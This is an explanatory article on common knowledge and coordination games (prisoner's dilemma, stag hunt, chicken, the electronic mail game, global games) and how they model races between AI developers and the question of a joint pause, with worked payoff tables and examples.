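# Common knowledge and coordination models of AI alignment and AI development races

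## What common knowledge and a coordination game are

In philosophy and game theory, a fact is common knowledge in a group when everyone in the group knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In a coordination game, each participant does best by matching what the others do, so her choice depends on what she expects them to do. The two ideas are connected because her expectations depend in turn on what she thinks the others expect her to do.

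Researchers have used common knowledge and coordination games to model two problems in artificial intelligence (AI). One is competition between the companies or states that develop AI, each of which may be reluctant to slow down while the others continue. The other is alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what the people it serves want. Most of this work uses a few definitions introduced between 1950 and 1976, which are easiest to learn from a two-player game.

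### Players, payoffs and equilibrium

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each player, and a payoff for each player under every combination of strategies. A payoff is a number representing how good that player considers the outcome. In the game below, A and B each choose whether to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first. The numbers come from *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020), a research agenda on how powerful AI systems and the people who run them might fail to cooperate.

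| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best reply is the strategy that earns it the most against the other player's strategy. If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so A's best reply is to cooperate. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so A's best reply is to defect. B faces the same payoffs. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own. This game has two equilibria without randomness, one where both players cooperate and one where both defect.

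John Nash introduced the idea in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). In the paper, one combination of strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first earns that player the most against the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, which means choosing among their options at random with fixed probabilities. The proof maps each combination to the set of combinations that counter it, then uses a fixed-point theorem to show that some combination belongs to its own set.

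Nash noted in his last sentence that all equilibria give the players the same expected payoffs in a two-person game where one side's gain is always the other's loss, but that this need not be true in other games. In the table, for example, one equilibrium gives each player 3 and the other gives each player 1. The theorem guarantees that equilibria exist but doesn't determine which of them the players will reach.

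### Three games with the same four outcomes

Each player in the table faces four outcomes: mutual cooperation, mutual defection, cooperating alone and defecting alone. The three games that recur in writing on arms races and AI differ in how the players rank these outcomes.

In the prisoner's dilemma, each player ranks defecting alone first, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and cooperating alone last. Clifton gives these outcomes payoffs of 0, −1, −2 and −3. Defecting is the best reply to either move, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. Better information about the other player doesn't help, because A would defect even if A were certain that B would cooperate.

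The table shows the assurance game, also known as the stag hunt. Each player ranks mutual cooperation first, then defecting alone, then mutual defection, then cooperating alone. The older name, stag hunt, refers to hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone. Neither player wants to exploit a partner who cooperates, so the only reason to defect is fear that the partner will.

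Chicken takes its name from two drivers who race towards each other, where the first to swerve loses face. Swerving is cooperating and driving on is defecting. From best to worst, each player ranks the outcomes as defecting alone, mutual cooperation, cooperating alone and mutual defection, which is the crash. Clifton gives these outcomes payoffs of 1, 0, −1 and −10. Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so there are two equilibria in which one swerves and the other drives on, and the drivers disagree about which is better. In a third equilibrium, both randomise. With these payoffs, each swerves nine times in ten, and they crash on average once in a hundred meetings.

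Clifton distinguishes the games by two payoff differences, both taken from earlier work on social dilemmas. "Greed" is what a player gains by defecting when the other cooperates. "Fear" is the loss a player avoids by defecting when the other defects. The prisoner's dilemma has both, chicken has only greed, and the assurance game has only fear. Beliefs matter so much in the assurance game because fear, unlike greed, stops being a reason to defect once a player is confident enough that the other will cooperate.

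### How confident a player has to be

How confident is enough? Let p be the probability that A assigns to B cooperating. Cooperating earns A an expected 3p + 0(1 − p), which is 3p. Defecting earns 2p + 1(1 − p), which is 1 + p. Cooperating is the better choice when 3p is larger than 1 + p, that is, when p is above one half. At exactly 50% the two choices are equally good. (If both players toss a coin, neither can do better by changing, so this is a third equilibrium, and a fragile one, since the slightest shift in either player's belief breaks it.)

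Game theorists use two standards to compare the equilibria of such a game. An equilibrium is payoff-dominant if it is better for every player than the alternative. Mutual cooperation is payoff-dominant here because it gives each player 3, while mutual defection gives each player 1. Risk dominance accounts for uncertainty about what the other player will do. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose strategy earns more on average against a partner who is equally likely to cooperate or defect. With the table's payoffs, both strategies average 1.5 against such a partner, so neither equilibrium risk-dominates the other.

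The tie breaks if cooperating alone gives a player −3 instead of 0 and the other payoffs stay the same. Cooperating then earns 3p − 3(1 − p), which exceeds 1 + p only when p is above 80%. The players still rank the four outcomes in the same order, and mutual cooperation is still an equilibrium and the best outcome for both. But a player who is 75% sure of the other will now defect, and mutual defection is risk-dominant. In general, the threshold is the fear term divided by the sum of the fear term and what a player loses by defecting on a cooperator. This gives 1/(1 + 1) in the first version and 4/(4 + 1) in the second. From a model that gives only the order of the payoffs, a reader can therefore tell which game the players are in, but not how confident they must be in each other to cooperate.

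B is making the same calculation about A. A's estimate of B should therefore depend on how likely A thinks B is to be confident about A, which depends on what A thinks B thinks A believes. This regress has no natural end, and philosophers and economists developed the concept of common knowledge to deal with it.

### Mutual and common knowledge

A fact is mutual knowledge when everyone in the group knows it, whether or not they know that the others do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) describes students who each arrive at class knowing that the instructor will be late. Each may think she is the only one who knows. If one of them says aloud that the instructor will be late, the fact becomes common knowledge, though nobody has learned anything new about the instructor.

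The difference can change what people do, as a much older puzzle shows. In its two-person version, Cathy and Jennifer have eaten barbecued ribs and both have sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one of them is messy, which both already know from looking at each other. He says he will ring a bell repeatedly until anyone messy has wiped her face. Neither moves at the first ring, but both reach for a napkin at the second.

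Cathy reasons, "If my face were clean, Jennifer would have seen that, and after the announcement she would have known that she was the messy one. She would have wiped her face at the first ring. She didn't, so I must be messy." Jennifer reasons in the same way. Without the announcement, the argument fails at its first step, because if Jennifer had seen a clean face, she would have had no reason to think that anyone was messy. The announcement let Cathy know that Jennifer knew someone was messy. The same argument extends to more diners. If k people are messy, all of them reach for their napkins at the kth ring.

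### Aumann's definition

The economist Robert Aumann formalized this kind of reasoning in *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976). The paper states common knowledge in words as an endless chain (both people know something, each knows that the other knows it, and so on), then gives a test for it that takes finitely many steps. Aumann needed the concept for a theorem about whether people with the same starting beliefs can knowingly disagree. The later discussion of shared priors covers this theorem.

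The test starts from a list of possible states of the world. The two diners have four: neither is messy, only Cathy is, only Jennifer is, or both are. Each person's information sorts the states into groups, and she can't tell apart the states within a group. This sorting is her information partition. Before the announcement, Cathy sees only Jennifer's face, so her groups are {neither, only Cathy} and {only Jennifer, both}. Jennifer sees only Cathy's face, so her groups are {neither, only Jennifer} and {only Cathy, both}. A person knows a fact when it holds in every state of the group she is in. When both are messy, each woman's group contains only states in which somebody is messy, so both know that somebody is.

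We can find what is common knowledge by taking all the groups of both people and merging any two that overlap, until none overlap. The result is the meet of the two partitions. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every state of the merged group that contains the true state. Before the announcement, all four states merge into a single group. That group includes "neither", so it is not common knowledge that somebody is messy, even when both are. "Both" and "neither" end up in the same group because in "both" Cathy can't rule out "only Jennifer", and in "only Jennifer" Jennifer couldn't have ruled out "neither".

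The announcement makes it common knowledge that somebody is messy. Both women would now recognise "neither" at once, because the cook would have kept quiet, so that state becomes a group of its own in both partitions. The other three states still merge with one another, and somebody is messy in all three. If neither woman moves after the first ring, that rules out "only Cathy" and "only Jennifer", since in either state the messy woman would have moved, and leaves "both".

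Aumann's definition is precise because it makes strong assumptions. It assumes that each person knows everything that follows from what she knows, and also knows what she doesn't know. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it must also be common knowledge which states each person's information lets her tell apart. Most formal models of AI races make some version of these assumptions.

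### Lewis's definition

Seven years before Aumann, the philosopher David Lewis asked in his book *Convention* (1969) what kind of situation makes a fact common knowledge. His definition, which *Reasoning with reasons* (Vromen, 2023) quotes in full, requires a state of affairs, called the basis, such as the cook speaking aloud in front of both diners. Everyone must have reason to believe that the basis holds, and the basis must indicate to everyone both that everyone has reason to believe it holds and that the fact in question is true. The basis "indicates" something to a person if her reason to believe that the basis holds would thereby give her reason to believe that thing.

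If people also have reason to think that they share background information and standards of reasoning, the whole chain follows. Cathy has reason to believe that the cook spoke, and therefore that somebody is messy. His speaking also indicates to her that Jennifer has reason to believe he spoke. Since Cathy has reason to think that Jennifer draws the same conclusions she does, Cathy has reason to believe that Jennifer has reason to believe that somebody is messy. Repeating this step gives every higher level.

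These are reasons to believe, which people may have without thinking them through. This answers the common objection that no human mind could hold an infinite series of thoughts about other people's thoughts. Lewis later called the name "common knowledge" "unfortunate", because the definition doesn't ensure that the belief is knowledge or even true. Vromen notes that Lewis's argument also relies on a step he never proved, from "we reason alike" to "you will conclude what I conclude", and later philosophers have had to add it as an assumption.

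A situation can fit one definition and not the other, as in a puzzle by the philosopher Harvey Lederman. Two game show contestants, Roman and Columba, face each other across a stage with a toy sailboat on it. If its mast is taller than 100 cm and both press a button, both win money. A contestant who presses alone pays a penalty. The mast is 300 cm tall, and anyone would say that it is plainly, publicly taller than 100 cm. But nobody judges height exactly. If the margin of error is 10 cm, then for all Roman knows, the mast looks 290 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew, it would look 280 cm tall to him. Twenty such steps lead to a mast that looks only 100 cm tall, so the endless chain of knowledge breaks.

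Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, reply that Lewis's version survives. Roman can't rule out that the mast looks 290 cm tall to Columba, but failing to rule something out is much weaker than having a reason to believe it, so the chain of reasons never gets down to 100 cm. The reply seems right, but it assumes that the shared view of the stage is a basis of the kind Lewis requires, and it secures publicity by asking for less than certainty. The economist Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, discussed in the next section, suggests that in at least one case less than certainty is not enough for people who have to act on it.

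### Focal points

People often coordinate without any announcement. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a couple who lose each other in a department store with no agreed place to meet. They can meet on any floor if both go there, so every floor is an equilibrium, and the payoffs give no reason to prefer one. Each therefore looks for a focal point, a place so obvious that both will know it is obvious to both.

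Schelling tested the idea informally on small groups. He asked his students where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two couldn't communicate, and they most often picked Grand Central Terminal at noon. In another test, three people won if they all wrote the letters A, B and C in the same order. In the three roles, 9 of 12, 10 of 12 and 14 of 16 people wrote ABC. If one person were drawn at random from each role, all three would have written ABC about 55% of the time, whereas three people choosing an order at random would agree about 3% of the time.

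Focal points depend on shared culture. A stranger to New York may never have heard of Grand Central, and two parties with different histories may find different things obvious. Focal points also only help players choose between equilibria. A prisoner's dilemma played once has only one equilibrium, in which both players defect, so a focal point cannot make mutual cooperation stable.

### Two developers who would both rather slow down

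Scholars of international relations had used all three games for decades, most famously to model arms races as prisoner's dilemmas, before AI researchers adopted them. Clifton gives two reasons for applying them to AI. The first is that the losses from failed bargaining may grow with the power of the parties. The second is that AI systems may be able to commit themselves, alter themselves and model one another in ways that people cannot, which could make cooperation easier or harder. Clifton also warns that many real conflicts don't fit a two-by-two table, because the parties have private information, negotiate over long periods and watch each other.

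Even so, the small table shows how two AI developers could both race even though each would rather that both paused. Let A and B be the developers. Cooperating means pausing (not advancing AI capabilities for a time), and defecting means racing (advancing them at full speed). Whether real developers have the payoffs of an assurance game is disputed, but suppose that these two do. If each puts the chance of the other pausing at 40%, both race, and each gets 1 instead of the 3 it would have got if both had paused. Each races because it doubts that the other will pause, not out of greed, and both doubts prove correct.

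Two developers who learn each other's preferences may still race. Developer A may know that B would like a joint pause but doubt that B knows the same about A. A then has reason to expect B to race out of caution, so A races too. Common knowledge of the payoffs would remove this doubt, but mutual racing would remain an equilibrium because racing is still the best reply to a rival who races. To pause with confidence, each developer needs to know what the other will do and that the other has the same assurance.

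## When knowledge is almost common

Announcements can go unheard and messages can get lost, so people often have something short of common knowledge. A small shortfall completely prevents coordination in some simple games and hardly matters in others, depending on the kind of shortfall.

### Two generals and an unreliable messenger

In what computer scientists call the coordinated attack problem, two divisions of an army camp on hills on either side of a valley that the enemy holds. If both attack at dawn, they win. A division that attacks alone suffers a catastrophic defeat, so neither general will attack unless he believes the other will. They can communicate only by sending a messenger through the enemy camp, and the enemy may catch him.

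Suppose the northern general sends word that he will attack. If the messenger gets through, South knows the plan, but North doesn't know that South knows. So South sends a confirmation. If it arrives, North knows that South knows, but South doesn't know that it arrived. Each delivery adds one level of knowledge, but the next level is still missing.

We can prove by induction that no finite number of messages makes the plan common knowledge. Let level 1 be the statement that South knows the plan, level 2 that North knows level 1, level 3 that South knows level 2, and so on. Common knowledge requires every level, so it is enough to show that level n + 1 is false if exactly n messages arrive. If none arrives, South doesn't know the plan, so level 1 is false. Now suppose that level n is false if exactly n − 1 messages arrive. If n messages arrive, the sender of the nth hears nothing back. For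 all he knows, the enemy caught his messenger and only n − 1 arrived, in which case level n would be false. So he doesn't know level n, which means that level n + 1 is false.

No number of messages makes it safe to attack. Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet prove this by contradiction in *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020). Suppose some number is enough, and take the smallest. The sender of the last message can't tell whether it arrived, so he is certain only that one fewer did, which is not enough. He therefore holds back, which contradicts the supposition. Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses proved a more general result in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge* (1990): a group cannot attain common knowledge when communication is not guaranteed, and without common knowledge it cannot reliably act simultaneously.

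These proofs are about certainty. North could send a hundred messengers and be almost sure that one got through, and a general who weighs probabilities might find that good enough.

### The electronic mail game

Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, studied players who do weigh probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* works through a version with two friends, Lizzi and Joanna, who want to dine together where their favourite chef is cooking. He is at branch A of a restaurant with probability 51% and at branch B with probability 49%. If the friends meet where he is, each gets 2. If they meet at the other branch, each gets 0. Going to A alone also pays 0, but going to B alone pays −4 because of an exorbitant parking fee. These are the payoffs when the chef is at B, with Lizzi's first:

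| | Joanna goes to A | Joanna goes to B |
|---|---|---|
| **Lizzi goes to A** | 0, 0 | 0, −4 |
| **Lizzi goes to B** | −4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Only Lizzi learns where the chef is. If he is at A, the computers send no messages. If he is at B, Lizzi's computer emails Joanna's, which automatically sends a confirmation. Lizzi's computer then confirms that message, and so on. Each message has a small chance of going missing, say 1%, and the exchange stops when one does, after an average of 100 messages. Each woman can see how many messages her own computer has sent.

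Suppose Joanna has received nothing. The chef is then at A with a probability of about 99%, and Lizzi, who knows this, has no reason to go to B. Joanna therefore goes to A, because she expects at least 1.98 from going there and a loss of nearly 4 from going to B.

Now suppose Lizzi has sent one message and heard nothing back. Either her message went missing (probability 1%), or it arrived and Joanna's confirmation went missing (probability 0.99 × 1%). The probability that Lizzi's message went missing is therefore 1/1.99, or about 50.25%, and in that case Joanna goes to A. Even if Joanna goes to B when the message arrives, Lizzi's expected payoff from B is −4(0.5025) + 2(0.4975), or about −1.02, compared with 0 from A. So Lizzi goes to A, although she knows the chef is at B.

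Joanna faces the same odds if she has received a message but no answer to her confirmation. Her confirmation probably went missing, in which case Lizzi has heard nothing and goes to A, so Joanna goes to A too. The same argument applies to every higher number of messages, because a player's last message is always slightly more likely to have gone missing than the reply to it. After 100 messages, both women know that the chef is at B, know that the other knows, and so on for dozens of levels, but they still go to A and get 0, as they would have if they had never communicated.

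The argument depends on the size of the penalty. If q is the probability that the other woman goes to B, the expected payoff from going there is 2q − 4(1 − q), which is positive only when q is above two thirds. Neither woman can ever be more than half sure that her last message arrived. If the penalty for going to B alone were 1 instead of 4, any probability above one third would be enough, and the argument would fail at Lizzi's first unanswered message. Rubinstein's result therefore applies when a player loses more by acting alone than it gains by acting together. Within that limit, according to *Faulty Communication*, the result still holds with more realistic timing of messages, and with more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

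### Common p-belief

In 1989, the economists Dov Monderer and Dov Samet proposed measuring closeness to common knowledge by probability instead of by the number of levels. A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does, and so on without end.

Suppose that Joanna's computer sends no confirmations. If the chef is at B and Lizzi's message arrives, Joanna is certain of it and Lizzi is 99% sure of it. So whenever the message arrives, both believe with a probability of at least 99% that it did. This makes its arrival, and the chef's being at B, common 99%-belief. Going to B now earns Lizzi 2(0.99) − 4(0.01), or 1.94. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, Monderer and Samet showed that this version has an equilibrium in which both women go to B when the message gets through. (Always going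 to A remains an equilibrium too.)

A single message without a reply thus allows coordination that a hundred confirmed messages did not. Each confirmation adds a level of knowledge, but a missing one gives the woman waiting for it a new reason to doubt. If Lizzi's first message goes unanswered, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Joanna never received it. If Joanna's first confirmation goes unanswered, she thinks it slightly more likely than not that Lizzi never received it and so has that doubt. The same reasoning applies however many messages have been confirmed, so with confirmations the chef's location never becomes common p-belief for any p above about 0.4975.

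Even with confirmations, the women could do well if they could bind themselves to a plan in advance. Suppose both plan to go to B after sending or receiving any message. Before the exchange starts, neither can expect to gain more than about 0.01 by changing her part, because the cases in which a change would help are rare. But if Lizzi's first message goes unanswered, she will want to abandon the plan. Monderer and Samet distinguished these two standards for an approximate equilibrium, one applied before players receive their information and one applied after.

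It also helps if the players learn the news in the same way. In *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003), a mediator informs both of them. A player who receives the message has good reason to think that the other has received it too, and coordination on the risky choice is possible if messages are rarely lost. With the payoffs above and independent losses, each message must be lost less than one time in three.

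### Global games

Uncertainty about payoffs can have a similar effect without any messages at all. In 1993 the economists Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme introduced global games, in which each player has its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the payoffs. Morris and Shin, in *Global Games*, survey the theory that grew out of this and its use in models of coordination failure. Yildiz, in *Global Games*, a set of lecture slides, lists bank runs and currency attacks among the motivating cases and starts from a simple investment game:

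| | Other invests | Other does not |
|---|---|---|
| **Invest** | θ | θ − 1 |
| **Do not invest** | 0 | 0 |

The entries are one player's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed. Suppose θ is common knowledge. Whatever the other player does, not investing is best if θ is below 0, and investing is best if θ is above 1. Between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria in which neither player randomizes: both invest, or neither does.

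Now suppose that each player sees only a private signal, equal to θ plus a small random error. The errors are independent and symmetric around zero, and before the signals arrive, every value of θ over a wide range is equally likely. A player with signal x therefore expects θ to be x on average. Investing yields θ if the other player also invests and θ − 1 if not, so its expected payoff is x minus the probability that the other player does not invest.

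Suppose each player invests only when its signal is above some threshold k. A player whose signal is exactly k must be indifferent between investing and staying out, since otherwise it would want to move the threshold. The other player's signal is equally likely to be above or below k, so that player stays out with probability ½. The expected payoff from investing is therefore k − ½, and setting this equal to 0 gives k = ½.

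This shows what a common threshold must be, but not that the players must use one. To show that, we start with extreme signals and work inwards. A player with a signal below 0 never invests. A player with a signal just above 0 doesn't invest either, because it thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that the other player's signal is below 0 and that the other player will stay out. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.05 and 0.05, this first round rules out investing for signals up to about 0.06. The second round uses that result to raise the bound to about 0.12, and further rounds bring it towards one half. Starting from signals above 1, where investing is always best, the same reasoning lowers the other bound to one half, so only one equilibrium is left.

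The threshold stays at one half however small the errors are. If both signals are 0.4 and the errors never exceed 0.05, each player knows that θ is at least 0.35 and that both would gain by investing together. Each also knows that the other knows they would both gain. But a player with a signal of 0.4 can't rule out that the other's is 0.3, a player with 0.3 couldn't rule out 0.2, and so on, so it is not common knowledge that θ is positive. The sailboat puzzle has the same structure, but here the lack of common knowledge changes what the players do. If investing stands for pausing and θ for the value of a joint pause, two developers with these signals would both go on racing.

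One half is also the point at which investing becomes risk-dominant, since investing earns θ − ½ on average against a partner who is equally likely to invest or not. Carlsson and van Damme's argument thus gives risk dominance a justification it otherwise lacks. Slight private uncertainty rules out the equilibrium that isn't risk-dominant, even if the players aren't especially cautious.

This uniqueness holds, however, only if private signals are precise enough compared with what everyone already knows in common. Park, Touri and Vasconcelos (2026), in *Strategic Delay and Coordination Efficiency in Global Games*, prove that their model, with very many players and a prior variance of 1, has a single threshold when the variance of the errors is below 2π. They also let players wait and see how many others have acted, in return for a smaller payoff. With a finite number of players and a large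 enough discount for waiting, at least as many players end up taking the risky action as in a game without this option. In the version with very many players, those who wait can work out θ exactly from the share who have already acted. Two equilibria then become possible again, and Park and colleagues assume that the players choose the better one. Some of the benefit of waiting in that version comes from this assumption.

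### Messages that always arrive

Halpern and Moses found that common knowledge can fail even on a perfectly reliable channel. Suppose Alice sends Bob a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob can't tell when she sent it. After two seconds, Alice knows that he has it. But it may have only just reached him, and then he would think she might have sent it one second earlier, too recently for her to know it had arrived. So she doesn't yet know that he knows that she knows he has it. She will know this after another second, but each further level like this takes one more second. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so Alice and Bob never reach it.

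A fact can become common knowledge only if everyone comes to know it at the same instant. Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) point out in *Common Knowledge, Regained* that because internet delays fluctuate, no new idea raised in a video meeting is common knowledge, by the usual definition, when the meeting ends. Even two people who look each other in the eye and shake hands on a deal don't have common knowledge of it, because their brains take slightly different times to register what they see.

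Gonczarowski and Moses propose a definition that refers to events instead of a shared moment. When Alice sends the message, she knows that Bob will know, when he receives it, that she knew when she sent it, and so on. The sending and the receipt can be hours apart, but it must be true in every possible course of events that either both happen or neither does. When knowledge doesn't change over time, the new definition agrees with the old one.

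Their main example again involves the two generals. Around noon, one of them learns whether conditions will favour an attack at sundown. An emissary is certain to reach the other general, but takes between one and two hours, and neither general has an accurate clock. Each needs an hour to prepare. Under the old definition, the fact that conditions are favourable doesn't become common knowledge before sundown, when it is too late to prepare. Yet it is clearly an equilibrium for the first general to start preparing when the emissary leaves and the second when he arrives. The new definition counts the message as common knowledge between them at those two events.

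This verdict on delay seems right, but it doesn't apply to messages that may never arrive. Gonczarowski and Moses say that the electronic mail game is a different kind of case, in which the players lack common knowledge in practice as well as formally. Two parties who are certain to observe each other's actions, even if late, are therefore in a better epistemic position than two whose messages may be lost.

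### An experiment with coffee

Bolander and colleagues tested how 802 participants behaved when they had many levels of knowledge but not common knowledge. In the scenario, two coworkers arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart, and each knows only her own arrival time. They like to meet for coffee in the canteen, but only if both arrive before 9:00. Otherwise, both should go to their offices. Each chooses where to go without communicating, then states how certain she is that the other made the same choice.

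Someone who arrives at 8:50 knows that she is in time, but her colleague may be arriving at 9:00. If she arrives at 8:40, she knows that both are in time. If she arrives at 8:30, she also knows that her colleague knows this. Each ten minutes earlier adds another level of knowledge, but no arrival time makes it common knowledge. The backward argument from the electronic mail game applies here too. Going to the canteen is dangerous for someone who arrives at 8:50, so it is also dangerous for someone who arrives at 8:40, because her colleague may be arriving at 8:50, and so on back to 8:10.

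The main experiment had 680 online participants, who began with a bonus of $10 and played up to ten rounds. Depending on the certainty they had stated, they lost as little as one cent for meeting in the canteen, as little as two cents for meeting in the offices, and up to $9.21 for going to different places. A pair who always went to the offices with full confidence would each have kept $9.80. The average participant kept $2.36. Only 46 of the 340 pairs finished all ten rounds with any bonus left. A separate group of 122 students at the Technical University of Denmark played up to 30 rounds without pay and did only slightly better.

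Across the experiments, players went to the canteen about 90% of the time when they arrived at 8:40 and about half the time when they arrived at 8:50. When one of a pair arrived at 8:50, almost half the pairs ended up in different places. Players didn't converge on the office over the rounds. Afterwards, when asked what time would be safe if they could agree on one beforehand, about 75% named a time from 8:30 to 8:50, and under 4% correctly answered that no time was safe. Asked to imagine arriving at 8:10, 89% said it was common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though some may have meant the phrase in its everyday sense.

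Bolander and colleagues conclude that people mistake a few levels of knowledge for common knowledge. The players' answers support that, but their choices were less foolish than the losses suggest. Most people went to the canteen at 8:40, so a player who worked out the backward argument and switched to the office on her own would usually have missed her colleague. The players could escape the losses only if both switched, and they had no way to arrange that.

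### Why people coordinate anyway

The obvious objection to all these results is that people meet, trade and act together every day without infinite chains of knowledge. Lederman (2017), in *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, illustrates this objection with generals who exchange seventeen messages, stay in camp, and have to explain to the Queen that seventeen weren't enough. He notes that in experiments on close variants of the problem, many people choose the equivalent of attacking after a few messages. He thinks a theory of ordinary rationality should not imply that they are all irrational.

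Lederman blames the assumption that it is common belief between the generals that they are rational, where "rational" means that a general attacks only if he believes the other will. Suppose North attacks. If he is rational, he believes South will attack. If he also believes that South is rational, he believes that South believes North will attack. Each further level of belief about the attack requires a further level of belief about rationality. The proof also assumes that a general who attacks believes that he is attacking, and that this too is common belief. Under these assumptions, the generals attack only if it is common belief that they will, and messages can't create that common belief.

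The proof fails if the generals' belief in each other's rationality stops at a finite level, however high. Lederman shows this by constructing models in which both generals are rational and attack without common belief that they will. Similarly, in the electronic mail game, the players can coordinate on B after finitely many messages if one thinks it likely enough that the other would go to B even against her own interest.

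One could reply that people attack because they wrongly believe they have common knowledge, and the 89% in the canteen experiment suggest that many do. Lederman accepts that this may explain some behaviour, but he argues that a general could know they lack common knowledge and still attack. A general who has received his fourth message knows that the other has received three. He thinks any sensible person would attack after three, so he attacks. Thomason, a philosopher who defends the value of common knowledge, objects to this reliance on a commonsense notion of rationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he would have us look at how people actually deliberate and come to hold attitudes in common.

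Lederman's argument seems to defend what people do well, but it doesn't guarantee that they will coordinate. His general has to guess how many messages the other considers enough. The canteen players had to make a similar guess about arrival times, and their worst losses came at 8:40 and 8:50, where guesses about the cut-off differed. They usually succeeded further from the cut-off, meeting in the canteen more than 80% of the time when both arrived before 8:50. More messages do help on this account, because with enough of them neither general would expect the other to hesitate.

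## Whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma or an assurance game

Announcements and messages can help two AI developers pause if they are in an assurance game, but not if they are in a prisoner's dilemma. Many people who want the United States to move fast think it is in a prisoner's dilemma with China.

### The argument that racing is always best

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct the argument before they criticise it. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task. The argument has four premises:

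1. Developers can build AGI soon.
2. A state that controls AGI while its competitors do not will have a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate all of them.
3. A state's security and prosperity depend on who gets this advantage.
4. Some rival is already racing for it or probably will.

If all of this is true, a state that races can dominate a rival that pauses, and racing is the only way to stop a rival that races from dominating. Each state therefore does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a joint race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign payoffs of 4 to racing alone, 3 to a joint pause, 2 to a joint race and 0 to pausing alone, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

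The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes two writers who think a treaty would not help. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that states which take AI seriously enough to fear it will also see that falling months behind could mean staying behind for good. Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a state can build without firing and keep for retaliation. He argued that if superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) is as dangerous as its critics believe, building it is the same act as firing it, and a state that held back would have nothing to retaliate with.

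The four premises leave out the possibility that the winner loses control of what it has built. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, many supporters of racing accept that this could happen. Some reply that research on controlling AI advances along with the most capable systems, so slowing down would add little safety. But any remaining risk falls on the winner as well as the loser, which changes the payoffs.

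### Adding a shared risk

Let A and B be two developers. If both pause, each gets 3. Each developer that races causes a disaster with probability p, independently of the other, and a disaster leaves both with 0. If there is no disaster, a developer that races alone gets 5, one that pauses alone gets 1, and two that both race get 2 each. These are A's expected payoffs:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
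| **A pauses** | 3 | 1 − p |
| **A races** | 5(1 − p) | 2(1 − p)² |

The last cell has a square because both racers have to avoid causing a disaster.

If B pauses, A does better by racing when 5(1 − p) is more than 3, which means when p is below 0.4. If B races, A does better by racing when 2(1 − p)² is more than 1 − p, which means when p is below 0.5. So the game is a prisoner's dilemma for p below 0.4 and an assurance game between 0.4 and 0.5. Above 0.5, pausing is better whatever B does. Here are four examples:

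| Risk per racer (p) | Both pause | A races alone | Both race | A pauses alone | Confidence in B's pause that A needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 3 | 4.50 | 1.62 | 0.90 | A races even if certain |
| 0.41 | 3 | 2.95 | 0.70 | 0.59 | about 68% |
| 0.45 | 3 | 2.75 | 0.61 | 0.55 | about 18% |
| 0.60 | 3 | 2.00 | 0.32 | 0.40 | none |

The last column follows from the threshold formula for assurance games. When p is 0.41, A loses 0.05 by racing if B pauses and about 0.106 by pausing if B races, so the threshold is 0.106/(0.106 + 0.05), or about 68%. When p is 0.45, the two losses are 0.25 and 0.055, and the threshold falls to about 18%. A rise of four percentage points in the risk therefore greatly reduces how much trust A needs in B before pausing.

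These are very high risks, though. At p = 0.4, two racers have a 64% chance of causing a disaster between them. The boundary is this high because, in the table, the payoff for disaster is only slightly worse than for losing the race, 0 instead of 1. If the payoff for disaster were −15, racing alone would stop being worthwhile at p = 0.1, since 5(0.9) − 15(0.1) = 3.

Pausing also becomes the better reply to a racing rival at a risk of only about 0.06, because the danger a second racer adds now outweighs the gain from keeping up. Between 0.06 and 0.1, each developer wants to do the opposite of what the other does, so the game is chicken. Above 0.1, each pauses whatever the other does. No value of p gives an assurance game with this payoff. A large enough shared risk removes the temptation to race while the other pauses, but the resulting game depends on how bad the disaster would be and how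 much risk each racer adds.

### How bad it is to lose

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* assumes that only the first developer to finish can cause a disaster, so a second racer adds no risk. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of a disaster, and p the probability that the winner causes one, and let the payoff be 0 if nobody builds superintelligence. A developer that races alone has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, which is positive only if p is below W/(W + D). If D is nine times W, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma once p reaches 10%.

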